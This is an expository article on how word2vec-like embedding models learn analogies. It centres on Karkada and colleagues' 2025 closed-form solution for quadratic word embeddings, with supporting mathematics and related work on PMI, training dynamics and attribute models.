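# Karkada, Simon, Bahri and DeWeese on how word2vec-like models learn concepts and analogies

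## Word2vec and the question of what it learns

Word2vec is an algorithm that turns each word into a list of numbers, called a word embedding or vector. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google published it in 2013, and it soon became a popular tool in language processing. Word2vec learns these vectors from raw text, without a dictionary or labels. Its only training task is to distinguish pairs of words that appeared near each other in the text from pairs drawn at random.

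The resulting vectors can be used to complete analogies, although this has no obvious connection with the training exercise. For "man is to woman as king is to ?", subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word, other than those three, is "queen". Training depends on the text only through how often words appear near each other, so it should be possible to calculate the final vectors from those frequencies. For more than a decade nobody could do this for models of the size people train. Karkada, Simon and colleagues did it for a close approximation of word2vec in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (2025).

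Much of word2vec's appeal to theorists is that it is tiny compared with a modern language model. In the abstract of the 2025 talk *On the emergence of linear structure in word embeddings*, Bahri described analogical reasoning as one of the simplest examples of an "emergent" capability, meaning one that a model develops without being directly trained for it.

### Analogies as arithmetic

*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced the standard test of this ability, along with skip-gram, the version of word2vec discussed here. To find the word that relates to "small" as "biggest" relates to "big", Mikolov and colleagues subtracted the vector for "big" from the vector for "biggest" and added the vector for "small". They then searched the vocabulary for the word, other than these three, whose vector was closest in direction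 to the result. The arithmetic works when the differences between the vectors match, as in man − woman ≈ king − queen. Karkada and colleagues call the difference between the vectors of two related words a task vector.

The test set has 8,869 questions about meaning (capitals, currencies, family relations) and 10,675 about grammar (plurals, tenses, comparatives). Only the exact word counts as correct, so a synonym is an error. Skip-gram vectors of 640 numbers each, trained on 320 million words, got 55% of the meaning questions and 59% of the grammar questions right. A recurrent neural network that took about eight weeks to train on one processor got 9% and 36%. The vocabulary has 82,000 words, so lucky guesses contribute practically nothing to these scores.

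### A pull and a push

Two sets of probabilities summarize the text. $P_i$ is the share of all words in the text that are word $i$. $P_{ij}$ is the probability of getting the pair $i$ and $j$ by picking a word at random and then one of its neighbours, where a neighbour is any word within a window of fixed length. If words occurred independently, $P_{ij}$ would equal $P_i P_j$. Co-occurrence statistics measure how far real text departs from that. Suppose "piano" and "violin" each make up one word in a thousand. By chance, the pair would have probability one in a million. If its actual probability is eight in a million, the words occur together eight times as often as they would by chance.

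Skip-gram began as a model that predicts the neighbours of each word. Doing this directly requires computing a score for every word in the vocabulary at every step, which is impractical with vocabularies of a hundred thousand to ten million words. The first skip-gram models instead used hierarchical softmax, which arranges the vocabulary as a binary tree and needs only about 20 evaluations to make a prediction among a million words. In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) replaced the prediction with a simpler task called negative sampling, in which the model is given a few random words along with each real pair and learns to tell the real neighbour from the random ones. They deliberately gave up accurate probabilities because they only wanted good vectors. Goldberg and Levy (2014) found their terse account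 "somewhat cryptic and hard to follow", and wrote a separate note, *word2vec Explained*, to derive its central equation.

Training minimizes a quantity called the loss. In the notation of Karkada and colleagues it is

$$
L = \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{(i,j)\sim P_{ij}}\left[\Psi^{+}_{ij}\log\left(1+e^{-w_i\cdot w'_j}\right)\right] + \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{i\sim P_i,\; j\sim P_j}\left[\Psi^{-}_{ij}\log\left(1+e^{\,w_i\cdot w'_j}\right)\right]
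$$

Here $w_i$ is the vector for word $i$ when it is at the centre of a window, and $w'_j$ is the vector for word $j$ when it is a neighbour. Each word has two vectors, and users normally keep only the first. The inner product $w_i\cdot w'_j$ is computed by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. It is large when the vectors are long and point the same way, and negative when they point in opposing directions. $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average.

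The left-hand average is over real pairs. Its logarithm shrinks towards zero as the inner product grows, so training pulls the vectors of co-occurring words together. The right-hand average is over random pairs. Its logarithm grows with the inner product, so training pushes those vectors apart. Without this second average, every vector could grow in the same direction forever.

The coefficients $\Psi^+_{ij}$ and $\Psi^-_{ij}$ are weights on word pairs that represent word2vec's implementation choices. For instance, Mikolov and colleagues discarded many occurrences of very frequent words, since a model learns much less from seeing "France" near "the" than near "Paris". They also drew their random words from a flattened version of the word frequencies. Setting all the weights to 1 removes these adjustments. Each term in the resulting loss involves only two words, so none compares man − woman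 with king − queen.

### What word2vec would learn with unlimited room

For any one pair of words, the pull and the push balance at a definite value. Write $x$ for the inner product. With the weights at 1, the pull has strength $P_{ij}/(1+e^{x})$ and the push has strength $P_iP_j/(1+e^{-x})$. Setting them equal gives $e^x = P_{ij}/(P_iP_j)$, or

$$
w_i\cdot w'_j = \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}
$$

The right-hand side is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words, the logarithm of the ratio between how often they co-occur and how often they would by chance. Linguists had used it since 1990 to measure word association. For "piano" and "violin" above, it is log 8, about 2.1. A pair that co-occurs a quarter as often as it would by chance has a PMI of about −1.4, and a pair that never co-occurs has a PMI of minus infinity.

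Levy and Goldberg derived this result in 2014, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, for word2vec with any number $k$ of random words per real pair. Using $k$ random words just subtracts $\log k$ from every value. The result connected a neural method that few people understood with a statistic that linguists had been computing for years.

The logarithm also fits an informal explanation that Mikolov and colleagues had offered for why adding vectors gives sensible results. If the numbers in a vector behave like logarithms of the probabilities of surrounding words, then adding two vectors multiplies those probabilities, and words that are likely in both contexts rank highest. In their model, the sum of "Russia" and "river" was close to "Volga River". This explanation makes it plausible that addition is meaningful, but it doesn't predict which vectors a given text will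 produce.

Levy and Goldberg's derivation assumes that each inner product can take any value independently of the others, which is not true in a real model.

### Matrices, rank and eigenvectors

The reason lies in some linear algebra, which a vocabulary of two words is enough to show. Suppose that the ideal inner product of each word with itself is 2, and that of the two words with each other is 1. (Let each word have a single vector, for simplicity.) A matrix is a table of numbers, and the one that holds these targets is

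$$
M=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}
$$

A matrix acts on a list of numbers by taking the inner product of each of its rows with the list. This usually changes the list's direction, as when $M$ turns (1, 0) into (2, 1). But $M$ only stretches (1, 1) by a factor of 3, to (3, 3), and it leaves (1, −1) unchanged. Directions that a matrix only stretches are its eigenvectors, and the stretch factors are its eigenvalues. $M$ has the eigenvector (1, 1) with eigenvalue 3 and the eigenvector (1, −1) with eigenvalue 1. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it uses. For a symmetric matrix like $M$, the rank equals the number of nonzero eigenvalues, so $M$ has rank 2.

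Two numbers per word are enough to match every target. If the first word has the vector (1.22, 0.71) and the second has (1.22, −0.71), then each vector's inner product with itself is 2 and their inner product with each other is 1, up to rounding. The first coordinate comes from the eigenvector (1, 1), which has the same entry for both words, and the second comes from (1, −1), whose entries have opposite signs.

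With only one number per word, the model can no longer match the targets exactly. The sum of squared errors is smallest when the model keeps the direction with the larger eigenvalue and drops the other. Both words then get 1.22, and every inner product is 1.5. This keeps what the words have in common but loses the distinction between them. For larger symmetric matrices, with $d$ numbers per word, the best approximation in squared error likewise keeps the eigenvectors with the $d$ largest eigenvalues, as long as those eigenvalues are positive.

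### Ten thousand words in 200 dimensions

Karkada and colleagues worked with 10,000 words and 200 numbers per word, which is a typical ratio. The PMI matrix for that vocabulary has 100 million entries. The model has 2 million numbers for the centre vectors and another 2 million for the neighbour vectors, and whatever their values, the table of inner products has rank at most 200. Reproducing the PMI matrix would take as many dimensions as the matrix's rank, and Karkada and colleagues point out that practical models never have that many. So word2vec learns some compromise of rank 200, but infinitely many exist, and Levy and Goldberg's theorem doesn't determine which one it learns.

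Keeping the top 200 directions of the PMI matrix, as in the toy example, minimizes squared error. Word2vec instead minimizes a loss that weights an error on a frequent pair more heavily than the same error on a rare one, so its solution is different. With unlimited dimensions the weighting makes no difference, because the model can fit every pair exactly. When there are too few dimensions for an exact fit, the weighting affects which pairs have the larger errors, and finding the best weighted fit is in general a hard computational problem with no formula for its solution. Squared error also works badly with PMI itself, whose values fall towards minus infinity for pairs that almost never occur together. A least-squares fit uses much of its capacity on those pairs, and Karkada and colleagues found that the resulting vectors are far worse at analogies than word2vec's.

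Levy and Goldberg measured how far trained word2vec models fall short of the best possible value of their objective. They trained the models on 1.5 billion words of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of about 190,000. With one random word per real pair, the vectors missed that value by 31.4% at 100 dimensions, 29.4% at 500 and 7.4% at 1,000.

Levy and Goldberg also represented each word by its full row of the PMI matrix, about 190,000 numbers long, with negative entries set to zero. These representations came within 0.0001% of the best possible value. On a set of grammatical analogies they scored 44.5%, against 59.0% for word2vec with 1,000 dimensions. On a mixed set they scored higher than word2vec, 65.5% against 54.0%. Closeness to the PMI matrix is evidently a poor guide to how well a set of vectors completes analogies, so it matters which compromise a model makes. Levy and Goldberg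 conjectured that the weighting gave word2vec its edge on grammar.

Five years later, in 2019, the conference paper *What the Vec?* stated in its abstract that what the parameters of word2vec learn, and why it is useful, "largely remains a mystery".

### The 2025 paper

Earlier work had mostly kept the exact loss and tried to approximate its minimum. Karkada and colleagues instead replaced the loss with a close approximation and solved that exactly. Their solution covers the whole course of training as well as the end point, which is useful because gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that adjusts the vectors, may stop well before it reaches a minimum.

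Karkada and colleagues first posted the paper on 14 February 2025 under the title *Solvable Dynamics of Self-Supervised Word Embeddings and the Emergence of Analogical Reasoning*. They gave it its present title in May and revised it again in October. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, published it in the main track of its 2025 proceedings.

Dhruva Karkada and Michael DeWeese are at the University of California, Berkeley, and James Simon is at Berkeley and the AI company Imbue. Yasaman Bahri is at Google DeepMind, which funded Karkada. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Karkada derived the analytical results, ran all the experiments and wrote the manuscript with input from the others. Simon, who had studied stepwise learning in image models in 2023, proposed the initial line of investigation and offered insight at key points in the analysis. Bahri and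 DeWeese helped shape the research objectives and gave feedback and oversight throughout.

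## A solvable approximation of word2vec and its solution

The logarithms in word2vec's loss are what make it hard to solve. Karkada and colleagues replaced each one with the first terms of its Taylor series, a polynomial that matches the function closely near a chosen point. Write $x$ for the inner product of two word vectors. Around $x=0$,

$$
\log(1+e^{-x}) \approx \log 2 - \frac{x}{2} + \frac{x^2}{8}, \qquad \log(1+e^{x}) \approx \log 2 + \frac{x}{2} + \frac{x^2}{8}
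$$

The series has no cubic term, so the error grows slowly at first as $x$ moves away from zero. It is 0.005 at $x = \pm 1$, 0.07 at $x = \pm 2$, and about 0.7 at $x = \pm 4$. Word vectors usually start training close to zero, where the polynomial fits best.

They also gave each word one vector instead of two. If $W$ is the matrix whose rows are the word vectors, the table of all inner products is $WW^\top$, where $W^\top$ is $W$ with its rows and columns swapped. This table can't have negative eigenvalues, but the restriction matters little in practice. The matrix that the model is trained to match on Wikipedia has 4,795 eigenvalues that are zero or positive, and a model with 200 numbers per word can represent only 200 of them.

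Karkada and colleagues call embeddings trained this way quadratic word embedding models (QWEMs) because the new loss is quadratic in the inner products. QWEMs complete analogies nearly as well as word2vec, and they are not a new architecture.

### The target matrix

Set all the weights $\Psi$ to 1 for now. Dropping the constants and doubling the rest does not move the minimum, and it leaves the following contribution from words $i$ and $j$:

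$$
P_{ij}\left(\frac{x^2}{4}-x\right)+P_iP_j\left(\frac{x^2}{4}+x\right)=\frac{G_{ij}}{4}\left(x-M^*_{ij}\right)^2+\text{constant}
$$

The right-hand side comes from completing the square, with

$$
M^*_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\left(P_{ij}+P_iP_j\right)},\qquad G_{ij}=P_{ij}+P_iP_j
$$

Each pair therefore contributes a parabola to the loss. Its lowest point is at $M^*_{ij}$, the ideal inner product for that pair, and $G_{ij}$ sets its steepness. These ideal values form the target matrix, $M^*$. Each entry is the pair's actual probability minus its chance probability, divided by the average of the two.

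| How often the pair co-occurs | $M^*$ | PMI |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −2 | −∞ |
| A third as often as by chance | −1 | −1.10 |
| As often as by chance | 0 | 0 |
| 3 times as often | 1 | 1.10 |
| 10 times as often | 1.64 | 2.30 |
| 100 times as often | 1.96 | 4.61 |

PMI and $M^*$ nearly agree for word pairs that co-occur about as often as chance predicts. Karkada and colleagues show that PMI equals $M^* + M^{*3}/12 + M^{*5}/80 + \cdots$, so the leading correction is third order. The two differ for pairs that co-occur far more or far less often than chance predicts, because PMI is unbounded while $M^*$ stays between −2 and 2. This makes $M^*$ much better suited to least squares, since no single pair can have an enormous target inner product.

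Approximating the loss before limiting the model to 200 dimensions roughly preserves how word2vec's loss varies around zero. Reducing Levy and Goldberg's exact minimum, the PMI matrix, to 200 dimensions discards this information, because the matrix gives the location of the minimum but not how much the loss rises away from it. For example, a pair that never co-occurs contributes a term to word2vec's loss proportional to $\log(1+e^x)$, which is 0.69 at $x=0$, 0.007 at $x=-5$ and 0.00005 at $x=-10$. Moving $x$ from −5 to −10 therefore barely reduces the loss, but a least-squares fit that replaces minus infinity with −10 treats −5 as a large error.

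### The reweighting condition

The factors $G_{ij}$ still prevent a solution. Suppose two common words each make up 1% of the text, two rarer words each make up 0.01%, and both pairs co-occur about as often as they would by chance. An error on the common pair then adds 10,000 times as much to the loss as the same error on the rare pair.

Karkada and colleagues remove this imbalance by choosing the weights $\Psi$ so that $G_{ij}$ has the same value $g$ for every pair. Their example sets both $\Psi^+_{ij}$ and $\Psi^-_{ij}$ to $1/(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)$, which makes $g=1$ and leaves $M^*$ unchanged. This choice of weights speeds up training and removes the extra influence of frequent words, so words like "the" and "and" don't take up the model's few dimensions.

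Word2vec's own adjustments work in the same direction. Its code keeps each occurrence of a word of frequency $P$ with probability $10^{-5}/P+\sqrt{10^{-5}/P}$, capped at 1. This retains about 3% of the occurrences of a word that makes up 1% of the text, and 42% of those of one that makes up 0.01%. In the example, this subsampling reduces the imbalance from 10,000 to about 60, whereas the reweighting condition reduces it to 1. The condition requires symmetric weights, but word2vec's are asymmetric because it also flattens the distribution of its random words without flattening that of its centre words.

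### The best embeddings

Under the reweighting condition, the whole loss becomes

$$
L(W)=\frac{g}{4}\left\|WW^\top-M^*\right\|^2+\text{constant}
$$

where $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. This is the least-squares problem from the two-word example again, so the best embeddings with $d$ numbers per word use the top $d$ eigenvectors of $M^*$. (The general result is called the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem.) An eigenvector assigns one number to each word. If $v_k$ is the $k$-th eigenvector, scaled to length 1, and $\lambda_k$ is its eigenvalue, then the $k$-th number in the vector for word $i$ is

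$$
\sqrt{\lambda_k}\;v_k(i)
$$

In the two-word example, the eigenvalue 3 and the scaled eigenvector (0.71, 0.71) give each word the value 1.22 found earlier. Rotating all the word vectors together doesn't change their inner products, so every rotated version of the solution is equally good.

This result identifies the best low-rank compromise for the approximated model. Because $M^*$ depends only on word counts and the chosen weights, one can compute the best embeddings without training a model. For a vocabulary of 10,000 words, Karkada and colleagues built and factorized $M^*$ in about 10 minutes on a home computer, whereas training a QWEM or word2vec took 75 minutes.

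If the factors $G_{ij}$ vary freely, the target matrix stays the same but the problem becomes weighted, and Karkada and colleagues have no solution for it. *Low-Rank Matrix Approximation with Weights or Missing Data is NP-hard* (Gillis and Glineur, 2010) proves that even the one-dimensional case is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for all instances would also solve a huge class of problems that have no known efficient algorithm. The proof starts from a table of zeros and ones and puts very heavy weights on the zeros. A one-dimensional fit must then stay near zero there, so it can only reproduce a block of all ones. Finding the best fit amounts to finding the largest such block, which was already known to be NP-hard.

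The proof concerns the worst case, so it doesn't rule out a good method for the matrices that language produces. The problem is easy when each weight is a product of one factor per word, $G_{ij}=g_ig_j$, because rescaling the rows and columns makes it unweighted. Karkada and colleagues give the formula for this case too, but they use the constant condition for everything that follows.

### One S-curve per direction

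The theorem locates the minimum. It leaves open whether training gets there and what the embeddings look like on the way. To find out, Karkada and colleagues studied gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It turns training into a differential equation:

$$
\frac{dW}{dt}=\frac12\left(M^*-WW^\top\right)W
$$

The bracket is the remaining error. Because $W$ multiplies it, vectors close to zero hardly move, however large the error is.

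The equation is easiest to solve when the starting vectors already line up with the top eigenvectors of $M^*$. Each learned direction (a principal component of the embeddings, meaning one of the independent directions along which the word vectors spread out) then stays where it is and only grows. Let $s^2$ be the variance of the embeddings along one of them, here the sum of the squares of all the words' coordinates. With $\lambda$ as the matching eigenvalue,

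$$
\frac{d(s^2)}{dt}=s^2\left(\lambda-s^2\right),\qquad s^2(t)=\frac{\lambda e^{\lambda t}}{e^{\lambda t}-1+\lambda/s^2(0)}
$$

This is the equation for a population that grows exponentially until it runs out of room. The variance follows an S-curve, with a long wait near zero, a quick rise, and a plateau at $\lambda$. From a small start, it is half grown at time

$$
\tau=\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\lambda}{s^2(0)}
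$$

to a very good approximation. A direction with a larger eigenvalue grows earlier, and no direction affects any other.

The table gives $\tau$ for three example directions, with eigenvalues 4, 2 and 1, at two starting variances. It also gives the period in which each direction goes from 10% to 90% of its final variance.

| Eigenvalue | $\tau$ from 0.000001 | 10% to 90% | $\tau$ from 0.1 | 10% to 90% |
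|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.80 | 3.3 to 4.3 | 0.92 | 0.4 to 1.5 |
| 2 | 7.25 | 6.2 to 8.4 | 1.50 | 0.4 to 2.6 |
| 1 | 13.8 | 11.6 to 16.0 | 2.30 | 0 to 4.4 |

From the tiny start, each direction finishes growing before the next begins, so the loss falls in separate steps. Learning a direction completely lowers the loss by $g\lambda^2/4$, so the three drops are $4g$, $g$ and $g/4$. From a start of 0.1, all three directions grow at once. Each direction's rise takes the same time from either start, because its duration depends only on the eigenvalue. A smaller start lengthens the wait before each rise, especially for directions with smaller eigenvalues.

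Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) had already derived these curves for linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix, in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. They found that the time to learn a relationship between inputs and outputs is inversely proportional to its strength, apart from a logarithmic factor. Their solution assumed inputs uncorrelated with one another and starting weights already aligned with the data, but their simulations from small random weights followed nearly the same curves.

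Five years later they applied the result to learning about categories, in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018). In one example, the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The distinction between animals and plants explains more of the data than the one between birds and fish, so the network learns it first, much as children learn broad categories before narrow ones. The paper also shows that separate steps appear only when training adjusts two matrices that multiply each other, as $W$ and $W^\top$ do in a QWEM. In a network with a single matrix, all distinctions approach their final values at the same rate.

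### From aligned starts to random ones

In practice, training starts from random numbers rather than from vectors aligned to the eigenvectors of $M^*$, because finding those eigenvectors would already solve the problem. Karkada and colleagues argue that if the random numbers are small enough, the outcome is the same as from an aligned start, apart from a rotation of all the vectors.

While the vectors are tiny, $WW^\top$ is negligible and the equation reduces to $dW/dt=\frac12M^*W$. The variance along each eigenvector then grows by a factor of $e^{\lambda t}$. Suppose the variance starts at 0.000001 along two eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 4 and 2. By time 3, the variance along the first has reached only 4% of its final value, but it is already almost 400 times as large as the variance along the second. The embeddings therefore point mostly along the first eigenvector while they are still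 small. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, called this effect "silent alignment" in their study of neural networks with small starting weights, because it happens before the loss visibly falls. They also found that correlated inputs can weaken it.

Silent alignment explains the largest direction most directly. The smaller ones are harder to explain because a random start mixes all the eigenvectors along every axis of the embedding space. To track this mixing, Karkada and colleagues used the QR factorization, which writes any matrix as a rotation times a triangular matrix $R$. Rotations don't change inner products, so only $R$ matters. Its diagonal entry $R_{kk}$ measures how far the embeddings have grown along eigenvector $k$ on its own axis. An off-diagonal entry $R_{ij}$, with $i<j$, measures how much of eigenvector $j$ lies along the axis of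 eigenvector $i$, which has a larger eigenvalue. In an aligned start, all off-diagonal entries are zero.

Up to this point the equations are exact. Karkada and colleagues then discard the terms that contain products of off-diagonal entries. The diagonal entries now follow the same S-curves as before, and the off-diagonal ones obey

$$
2\,\frac{dR_{ij}}{dt}=\left(\lambda_j-R_{ii}^2-2R_{jj}^2\right)R_{ij}
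$$

At first the bracket is about $\lambda_j$, so the leak grows. Once direction $i$ has grown, $R_{ii}^2$ is close to $\lambda_i$, which is larger than $\lambda_j$. The bracket turns negative and the leak dies away. The argument therefore depends on how large the leak gets in the meantime. If the random starting numbers have variance $\sigma^2$, the peak of $R_{ij}^2$ scales as

$$
\left(\sigma^2\right)^{(\lambda_i-\lambda_j)/\lambda_i}
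$$

This factor goes to zero as the initialization shrinks, which justifies discarding those terms in the limit. It shrinks more slowly when the eigenvalues are closer. With $\sigma^2=10^{-6}$, the factor is 0.001 for eigenvalues 4 and 2, but 0.5 for eigenvalues 2 and 1.9. Reducing the 0.5 to 0.001 would require $\sigma^2=10^{-60}$. So when two eigenvalues are nearly equal, no practical initialization is small enough to keep their directions separate during training.

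Karkada and colleagues call this argument a derivation and conjecture that suitable bounds on the discarded terms would make it rigorous, which they leave to future work. Min and Vidal (2025), in *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow*, prove a theorem for the same kind of equation. Given distinct eigenvalues and a small enough initialization, they identify a time interval after each step in which $WW^\top$ stays within a chosen error of the best approximation of the corresponding rank. The initialization must be smaller when neighbouring eigenvalues are closer together.

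Their theorem doesn't cover word embeddings. It assumes the target has no negative eigenvalues, but more than half of the eigenvalues of $M^*$ are negative. It also requires at least as many embedding dimensions as words, and Min and Vidal leave the case with fewer dimensions to later work. Other extensions of the linear-network theory have a similar restriction. In *From Lazy to Rich*, Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024) found exact solutions for a much wider range of starting weights, but only for networks whose middle layer is as wide as the narrower of the input and output. A QWEM doesn't meet this condition because it represents 10,000 words in 200 dimensions.

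### Training time and model size

A model with $d$ numbers per word ends up learning the top $d$ eigenvectors of $M^*$. A larger model learns the same eigenvectors in the same order, so partway through training it resembles a smaller model that has finished. In the example with eigenvalues 4, 2 and 1 and a starting variance of 0.000001, at time 10 the directions with eigenvalues 4 and 2 are more than 99% grown and the third is about 2% grown. Stopping there would give practically the same embeddings, up to a rotation, as training a two-dimensional model to the end.

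Stopping a QWEM's training early limits the number of directions it learns, but those already learned have their full size. Early stopping is commonly used to keep models from fitting noise, and the usual explanation is that it keeps the weights small. Karkada and colleagues rely on this behavior of QWEMs when they compute embeddings for many values of $d$ directly from $M^*$ and treat the results as successive moments in the training of one large model.

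The equivalence holds only when the steps are well separated. With a starting variance of 0.1, the three directions are about 90%, 50% and 33% grown at time 1.5, and no fully trained smaller model has embeddings like that.

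## Where linear structure comes from and whether it carries over to language models

The theory derives word vectors from co-occurrence statistics, so whether those vectors can be used to complete analogies depends on those statistics. This leaves open why "man" should be related to "woman" in English text in the same way as "king" is to "queen". A separate question is whether a theory of word2vec is relevant to large language models, which are deep and nonlinear and learn from much more than word pairs.

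### The risk of a circular explanation

Karkada and colleagues criticized existing explanations of where linear structure comes from in the original version of their paper, *Solvable Dynamics of Self-Supervised Word Embeddings and the Emergence of Analogical Reasoning* (2025). Corpus statistics determine the vectors, but analogies have no accepted statistical definition. According to the paper, explanations will probably rest on circular assumptions until there is one. Karkada and colleagues therefore studied how and when analogies appear during training and set aside why text contains them.

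One popular assumption illustrates the danger. Several theorists postulated that for every word $\chi$ in the vocabulary,

$$
\frac{p(\chi\mid\text{king})}{p(\chi\mid\text{queen})}\approx\frac{p(\chi\mid\text{man})}{p(\chi\mid\text{woman})}
$$

If "beard" is five times as likely near "king" as near "queen", it should also be five times as likely near "man" as near "woman". Taking logarithms turns each ratio into a difference of two PMI values, so the four words' rows in the PMI matrix form a parallelogram. Word vectors that reproduce the matrix exactly also form a parallelogram. The proof is valid, but its assumption is nearly a restatement of its conclusion.

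Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, started from paraphrase instead. A group of words paraphrases another word if both predict roughly the same surrounding words, as "royal" and "man" together might for "king". When vectors factorize the PMI matrix, a good paraphrase makes the sum of the group's vectors close to the other word's vector, and the proof gives explicit terms for the error. An analogy is then a pair of word changes that involve the same added words, as when adding "royal" turns "man" into "king" and "woman" into "queen". This gives analogies a statistical definition, with errors that one could measure on a corpus. Karkada and colleagues still counted it among the unsatisfying explanations. It doesn't explain why text should contain matching paraphrases, which is much of the original puzzle.

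### Words as lists of attributes

Karkada and Bahri then joined two physicists in a more direct attempt. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, set out to explain four observations:

- Analogies already show up in the top eigenvectors of the co-occurrence table.
- They get better and then level off as the embeddings gain dimensions.
- They work better with PMI than with the raw ratios $P_{ij}/(P_iP_j)$.
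- They survive the deletion of every co-occurrence between the paired words themselves, such as "king" with "queen" and "man" with "woman".

In their model, a word is a list of $d$ attributes, each either +1 or −1: male or female, royal or not, noun or adjective. Every combination is a word, which gives $2^d$ words. Each attribute affects co-occurrence independently of the others. In the simplest case, where both values of each attribute are equally common,

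$$
\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}=\prod_{k=1}^{d}\left(1+s_k\,\alpha_i^k\alpha_j^k\right)
$$

Here $\alpha_i^k$ is the value of attribute $k$ for word $i$, and $s_k$, between 0 and 1, is the attribute's strength. The attribute multiplies how often two words co-occur by $1+s_k$ if they share a value and by $1-s_k$ if they differ.

The logarithm turns this product into a sum:

$$
\text{PMI}_{ij}=\text{constant}+\sum_{k=1}^{d}\gamma_k\,\alpha_i^k\alpha_j^k,\qquad \gamma_k=\tfrac12\log\frac{1+s_k}{1-s_k}
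$$

Giving each word $i$ a vector with the entries $\sqrt{\gamma_k}\,\alpha_i^k$ reproduces the whole table apart from the constant. Each attribute gets its own direction, and stronger attributes get larger eigenvalues. "King" minus "queen" equals "man" minus "woman" exactly, regardless of the attributes' strengths, because both differences lie along the gender direction.

Raw ratios behave differently because their table also has eigenvectors for products of attributes. This example uses only the four words above, with strength 0.5 for gender and 0.8 for royalty. The product of the two attributes is +1 for "king" and "woman" and −1 for "queen" and "man", so any weight on it makes king − queen and man − woman point in different directions. The table below compares the ratios, PMI and the QWEM target $M^*$, which equals $2\tanh(\text{PMI}/2)$. The last column gives the cosine between king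 − queen and man − woman when the embeddings keep all the positive eigenvalues, and a cosine of 1 means the two differences are parallel.

| Table to factorize | Royalty eigenvalue | Gender eigenvalue | Product eigenvalue | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratios | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.11 |
| $M^*$ | 3.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| PMI | 4.4 | 2.2 | 0 | 1 |

For the ratios and $M^*$, the product has the smallest positive eigenvalue, so embeddings with one fewer dimension would drop it and make the differences parallel. A smaller model can therefore have cleaner analogies than a larger one. The exact result for PMI holds only approximately for $M^*$, and the approximation improves as the attributes get weaker.

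Korchinski and colleagues simulated the model with eight attributes. Embeddings built from PMI completed every analogy once they had at least eight dimensions. Embeddings built from the raw ratios, without PMI's logarithm, did well only at certain numbers of dimensions, and when the attributes varied widely in strength, they got worse as dimensions were added. On Wikipedia, with 10,000 words and the standard analogy questions, PMI also did better than the raw ratios, and its accuracy levelled off at high dimensions.

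In the model, deleting all pairs that differ only in gender has little effect because it changes only $2^d$ of the table's $2^{2d}$ entries. That shifts the eigenvalues, which are of order $2^d$, by at most about $2^{d/2}$. With $d = 12$ attributes, the shift is at most about 64, while the eigenvalues are in the thousands. The gender direction survives because it depends on how "king" and "queen" co-occur with every other word. When Korchinski and colleagues removed the relevant pairs from the Wikipedia table, accuracy barely fell.

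The same reasoning applies to the unrealistic assumption that every combination of attributes is a word. In a simulation with twelve attributes, they kept a random 15% of the 4,096 words and added noise. Dropping the other words removed more than 97% of the table, but analogies still worked very well in twelve or more dimensions.

This model partly answers the warning about circularity. It defines an analogy statistically, as two pairs of words that differ in the same attribute, and it has consequences that were not built into it, such as the harm done by product directions. But the postulate about "king" and "queen" above follows in one line from the assumption that attributes act independently, so the explanation now depends on that assumption. Testing it properly would mean identifying the attributes of real words without looking at their embeddings, then checking whether their effects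 on co-occurrence multiply. Korchinski and colleagues ran a weaker test, comparing the model's overall behavior with Wikipedia's, and all four observations they set out to explain were already in the literature. They note that the model leaves out words with several meanings, such as "bank", and attributes that form hierarchies.

### From word pairs to next-token prediction

The case for applying these results to larger models starts with the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models encode concepts as directions or flat subspaces in their internal space. If it holds for gender, switching from male to female moves a model's internal vector in about the same direction for monarchs as for commoners. Researchers rely on this when they train a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept from the internal vectors, or when they steer a model by adding a direction to those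 vectors. Word2vec's task vectors are the oldest example of such directions.

Simon has called the word2vec result a "promising bridge" from theory to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how trained networks compute their outputs. Interpretability researchers usually find directions by searching a trained model, whereas the theory derives them from the data. Simon, Daniel Kunin, Karkada and others use solvable models as part of a broader argument for a theory of deep learning in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026).

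Karkada and colleagues base their own argument on what the two kinds of model learn from. A word embedding model compresses a table with two indices, one for each word of a pair. A language model that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the preceding $L-1$ tokens compresses a table with $L$ indices, which holds the probability of every sequence of $L$ tokens. Both kinds of model use gradient descent on raw text, have far too few parameters to store their table, and end up with vectors whose geometry is useful for other tasks.

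With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the table for word pairs has $10^8$ entries and the table for ten-word sequences has $10^{40}$. Almost all of the larger table is empty because most sequences never occur. Karkada and colleagues think this sparsity is why language models succeed at all. They conjecture that a general theory of when these models reason well or hallucinate will need a description of how models learn large sparse tables. They don't have such a description, and the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, which made the word2vec problem solvable, has no general equivalent for tables with more than two indices.

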